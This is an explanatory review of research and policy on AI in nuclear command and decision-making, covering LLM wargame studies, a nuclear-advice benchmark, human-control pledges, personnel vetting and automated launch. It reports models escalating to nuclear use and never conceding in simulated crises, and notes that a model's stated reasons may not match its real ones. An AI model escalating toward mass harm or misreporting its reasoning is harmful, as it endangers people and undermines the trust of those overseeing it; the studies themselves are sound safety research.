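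On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The rates for each model were:

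| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had escalated a less severe choice. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

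Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look far more restrained than it was under one.

The rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory from the other, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the particular scenarios they came with.

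### Panda and Reddie's reply

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) praise Payne's design and direct most of their criticism at how others used the study. Some commentators took it as proof that AI in military systems must lead to dangerous escalation. Others thought AI could now run wargames cheaply and without people.

Panda and Reddie think both camps misunderstand what a wargame is for. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers put people into an imagined one and observe how they reason. They want to know, for example, which intelligence the players discount, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. The discussion afterwards, in which players explain their choices, is essential. A game between models shows how models behave, rather than how people do, and nobody can fully explain why a model made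 a given move.

Payne accepts much of this and calls his subject "machine psychology". But he also uses the games to test theories of how states behave, and the objection does apply there. His 780,000 words of model reasoning also can't replace a debrief, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, as GPT-3.5's explanations in the thesis showed.

Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising, given the models' training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, dwell on threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments' public doctrine skews the record further, because states overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their deterrent threats credible, while officials voice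 their doubts in closed meetings that never become training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but uncertain. They want strategists to write more about restraint and ways out of a crisis, partly because models will be trained on it.

They are less accurate about another possible cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. They write that Payne's hypothesis links this training to a tendency to escalate. Payne's paper suggests almost the opposite, that the training made GPT-5.2 restrained by default and that a deadline could overcome this restraint.

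Panda and Reddie would rather use models to help people run and play wargames. A model could write scenarios and news updates, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and check the plot for contradictions before play begins. During the game it could suggest how an adversary might respond, or help the organisers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards it could search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns and for moments when players' stated reasons did not fit their decisions, though a person would still interpret the results.

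Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, is more hopeful about what simulations can reveal about human conflict. He runs models hundreds of times through scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. They tend to use nuclear weapons first when they face defeat in a regional war, well before their state is in danger. His exercises with human players suggested the same pattern. But he gives the models doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, which may explain some of the agreement between models and players.

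### If models do advise leaders

The models' tendencies matter once people ask the models for advice, even if Payne's games reveal nothing about people. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use models for decision support.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, come closer to testing that role. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios involving real nuclear states. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

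Part of the difference from Payne's 95% arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count answers. An average game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the game itself, which included a rival, deadlines and a reward for escalation. GPT-5.2 had the same training in both studies, so the strategic literature that Panda and Reddie blame cannot be the whole explanation.

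The advice also varied from run to run. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one well-argued recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it. Asking several times and showing the range of answers would be an easy precaution.

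The wording of the question also affected the advice. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate by about four percentage points. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. An aide could therefore unintentionally skew the advice by how they describe the crisis.

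Jensen and colleagues have no human experts' answers to compare with the models', so they cannot say whether the models are more hawkish than a president's usual advisers. Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne tested, as he expected, so his exact rates are a poor guide to any system a military might buy now. A wargame of the kind that Panda and Reddie favour could test how much a current model's advice changes what human players do, with only some of the players knowing that a model had drafted their options.

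## Human control, reliable staff and pressure to automate

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. This is the best-known international promise about AI and nuclear weapons, but it would allow a president to order a strike because a language model recommended it, since the president would still have made the decision.

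The United States had already gone further on its own in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Defense Department's statement of nuclear policy. It committed to keeping "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he had suggested such a commitment in 2021, and that Pentagon staff found it odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

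### What the promises leave open

The words "informing and executing" extend the American promise to cover the warning that precedes a decision and the order that follows it. The table applies both promises to particular uses of AI, based only on the promises' wording.

| Use of AI | 2022 US promise | 2024 US–Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Assessing a warning | Allowed, with a human in critical steps | Not covered |
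| Briefing the president or drafting strike options | Allowed, with a human in critical steps | Not covered |
| Routing the launch order | Allowed, with a human in critical steps | Not covered |
| Choosing targets after the president approves a strike | Unclear | Not covered |

Even the broader promise is easy to meet. It does not define "critical", and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a fused score, without seeing the raw data, still counts as being in the loop.

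Pranay Vaddi gave an example of the last row on the same podcast. A president approves an option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous conventional weapons already in the region then find and hit mobile launchers without further human approval. Vaddi was looking about 30 years ahead, and he said no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. McGuire thinks some of the gaps should stay open. He considers a ban on all AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for detection and warning.

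Neither promise is legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" this year, so the 2022 review remains the most recent formal one. Elbridge Colby, who leads the new review, told senators in March that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to the association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. That policy predates the human-in-the-loop sentence. Colby's praise for the older policy does not cancel the human-in-the-loop sentence, but the new strategy could leave it out.

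Vaddi declines to call the 2024 statement an agreement, describing it only as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. A Lawfare podcast host said that, as far as anyone knew, Trump had not rescinded it as of July 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not mention them specifically in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

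Analysts disagree about how much the 2024 statement achieved. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement's main value is in showing that major powers can agree on the subject at all. Both are probably right, but the statement does not restrict the uses of AI that the two countries' armed forces want.

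### Panda on people and organisations

In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda discusses whether the humans in the loop are fit for the job, which promises of human control don't address. He points to the Personnel Reliability Program as a model.

The programme dates from the 1960s and does not cover the president. Before people may handle, guard or help launch nuclear weapons, or fill certain command-and-control posts, investigators check their backgrounds. A certifying official, often the unit's commander, then reviews their medical and personnel records and interviews them. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must then report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking or a marked change in behaviour, and those in the programme must report their own problems. The official can suspend someone or remove them permanently.

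Panda concedes that the programme has had lapses but thinks the principle is sound. One weakness is that it relies on colleagues to report each other's problems. In 2016 military investigators found that a group of airmen who guarded nuclear missiles in Wyoming had been using LSD off duty, and colleagues who share a secret like that are unlikely to report it.

Panda wants the programme to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command and control. He argues that the people who operate, maintain and monitor AI systems in sensitive settings need to be reliable and capable. He also cites numerous public reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI. He names no cases and does not claim that any involved nuclear staff, so the reports are a reason to look for the problem in nuclear units rather than evidence that it exists there.

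The essay does not describe what an expanded programme would do. Such a programme would presumably have to cover new jobs, such as selecting training data for a warning classifier or approving updates to it. An engineer doing this work can affect every later alert without going near a missile. Many such engineers work for private companies. The Pentagon could hardly vet all of an AI company's staff, but it could vet the few who install and alter the version in military use, especially if that version stays off outside networks.

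The programme would also have to look for new problems. A supervisor might notice that an officer no longer checks the sensors behind a score, or has come to depend on a chatbot for personal advice. But staff would hide these problems if they could lose their jobs for admitting them, so the programme would need a way to report them without automatic suspension.

Vetting is limited as a safeguard against automation bias because it is meant to find unusual people, and the bias is common among ordinary ones. No background check would have identified the participants who launched on bad advice in the experiment modelled on Petrov's choice. Better displays and practice with failing software would probably help the average officer more than vetting, which might still catch the exceptional case.

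Because Panda thinks past nuclear crises came mainly from human and organisational failings, he also argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, cannot be enough. A perfectly aligned warning system could still be used by a headquarters that punishes officers for slow reports, or one where nobody passes on news of a rocket launch, as happened in Russia in 1995.

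Panda expects a good safety culture to be hard to build under pressure to deploy quickly, cut corners on certification and testing, and keep up with rivals. The federation's report points to such pressure in the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, which presents military adoption of AI as a race. Adoption may be slower in nuclear operations, though Scharre and Depp mention one use that is going ahead, in NC3 cybersecurity.

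Panda is wary of taking the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons much further, and he discussed its limits in the Angry Planet podcast episode *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. In the essay, he argues that inspectors can define a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium but not of computing power, which is also largely in private hands.

### Why a state might automate anyway

Everything so far assumes that governments want to keep humans in control, but *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why one might not. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve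 to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching.

The Soviet retaliation system Perimeter was defensive, and in Schwartz and Horowitz's account it left the final launch decision to a human by passing launch authority to an officer in a bunker. They are more concerned about a fully automated system that helps an aggressor keep what it has seized.

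Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. In the hypothetical scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike on NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin retains the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

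| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by 9 percentage points |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed military action in Estonia, compared with 10.9% of the others. Schwartz and Horowitz had stressed in the description that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that line from the later experiments, which may be why the effect on backing down was weaker in the second.

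The result for members of Parliament is the most important and the hardest to interpret. In theory, automation works by making the threat more believable. But the politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference represents only about ten people, and each politician saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to answer the two differently.

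Participants learned from British and American intelligence that the system was switched on, but a real leader would have to convince an enemy of this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that no state would share the program's code, that leaders hate giving up control, and that if automation brings an advantage, states will bluff about having it. They reply that the enemy need not be certain, since a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough, particularly if the leader is losing a war or is known to distrust the army.

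The strongest argument against automation is that a false alarm would lead to a launch, because the system in the scenario depends on early warning and there would be no Petrov to doubt it. Members of the public seemed to understand this risk. In the first experiment, automation raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of hacking and advise NATO countries never to build such a system. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom they cite, have instead argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington.

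Some governments would be more tempted to automate than others. In his essay for the federation, Austin Long notes that the United States can rely on a clear line of succession and on commanders it trusts. Soviet leaders had neither, so they built Perimeter. Long imagines a ruler in the same position today who wants an AI copy of himself to take over if he dies, though nobody knows whether a faithful copy is possible. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

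Panda has discussed these pressures as an interviewer in the podcast episodes by Schwartz and colleagues and by Reiner and Panda, but he does not appear to have published his own view on whether automated threats would work.

### Making human control work

The Federation of American Scientists drew up a list of policy options after its February 2026 roundtable. It stressed that individual participants did not necessarily endorse them, and Panda does not appear to have done so publicly.

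One option is a testing regime built for nuclear systems, which would examine false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how officers and software perform together in realistic conditions. Participants observed that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate would mean little. Testing people and software together matters because better software can make their combined performance worse. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms and its crew catches nine. A new one produces only four, but the crew has come to trust it and catches two, so the number of false alarms that get through rises from one to two. This option is closest to Panda's essay, in which he warns against cutting corners on testing.

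The federation also wants "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool could take on a role in decision-making. Long's essay does not propose firebreaks, but it shows how a tool's role could expand gradually. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, the Black Book. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. The software could then offer information that the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably be riskier than the last. A firebreak would make sense before the software starts choosing what the president sees.

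Several commentators support limiting AI by function. The federation would deny AI any authority to launch and begin by using it for maintenance, logistics and image sorting. Long also considers maintenance low-risk, but not software that independently redesigns an attack already under way, for example after a missile fails. McGuire would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Views differ more on communications. Long puts AI that restores broken links for launch orders at the lower end of the risk scale, while Panda, in his November post on self-healing networks, calls such uses of agents tempting but dangerous.

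Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral treaty against automated launch, which each signatory would also write into its own law. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible, but argue that a formal promise would increase the consequences of cheating. They also propose threatening sanctions against any state that builds an automated launch system. The treaty would not cover AI used for warning or advice. Panda is not known to have taken a public position on the proposal.

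In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) make a more ambitious proposal. They want states to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and let each decide how to stay below it. They model this on nuclear power, where American regulators set a limit in 1986 of one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. To estimate the risk, analysts trace each way an accident could start and multiply together the chances of each safeguard failing.

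Suppose, purely for illustration, that software reports a nonexistent attack once in ten years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 such errors, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of the reports that reach them. The yearly risk is then:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000

This just reaches the limit. But if officers trust whatever has passed the backup check and miss half of the remaining errors, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1 in 200,000, even though a human is in the loop throughout.

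Nobody can measure such fractions well for a crisis that has never happened. Saltini and Pan concede that the method has particular trouble with human error, organisations and safety culture, the causes Panda emphasises. He does not appear to have commented on their proposal. Saltini and Pan think trying would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments would learn how little a promise of human control guarantees.
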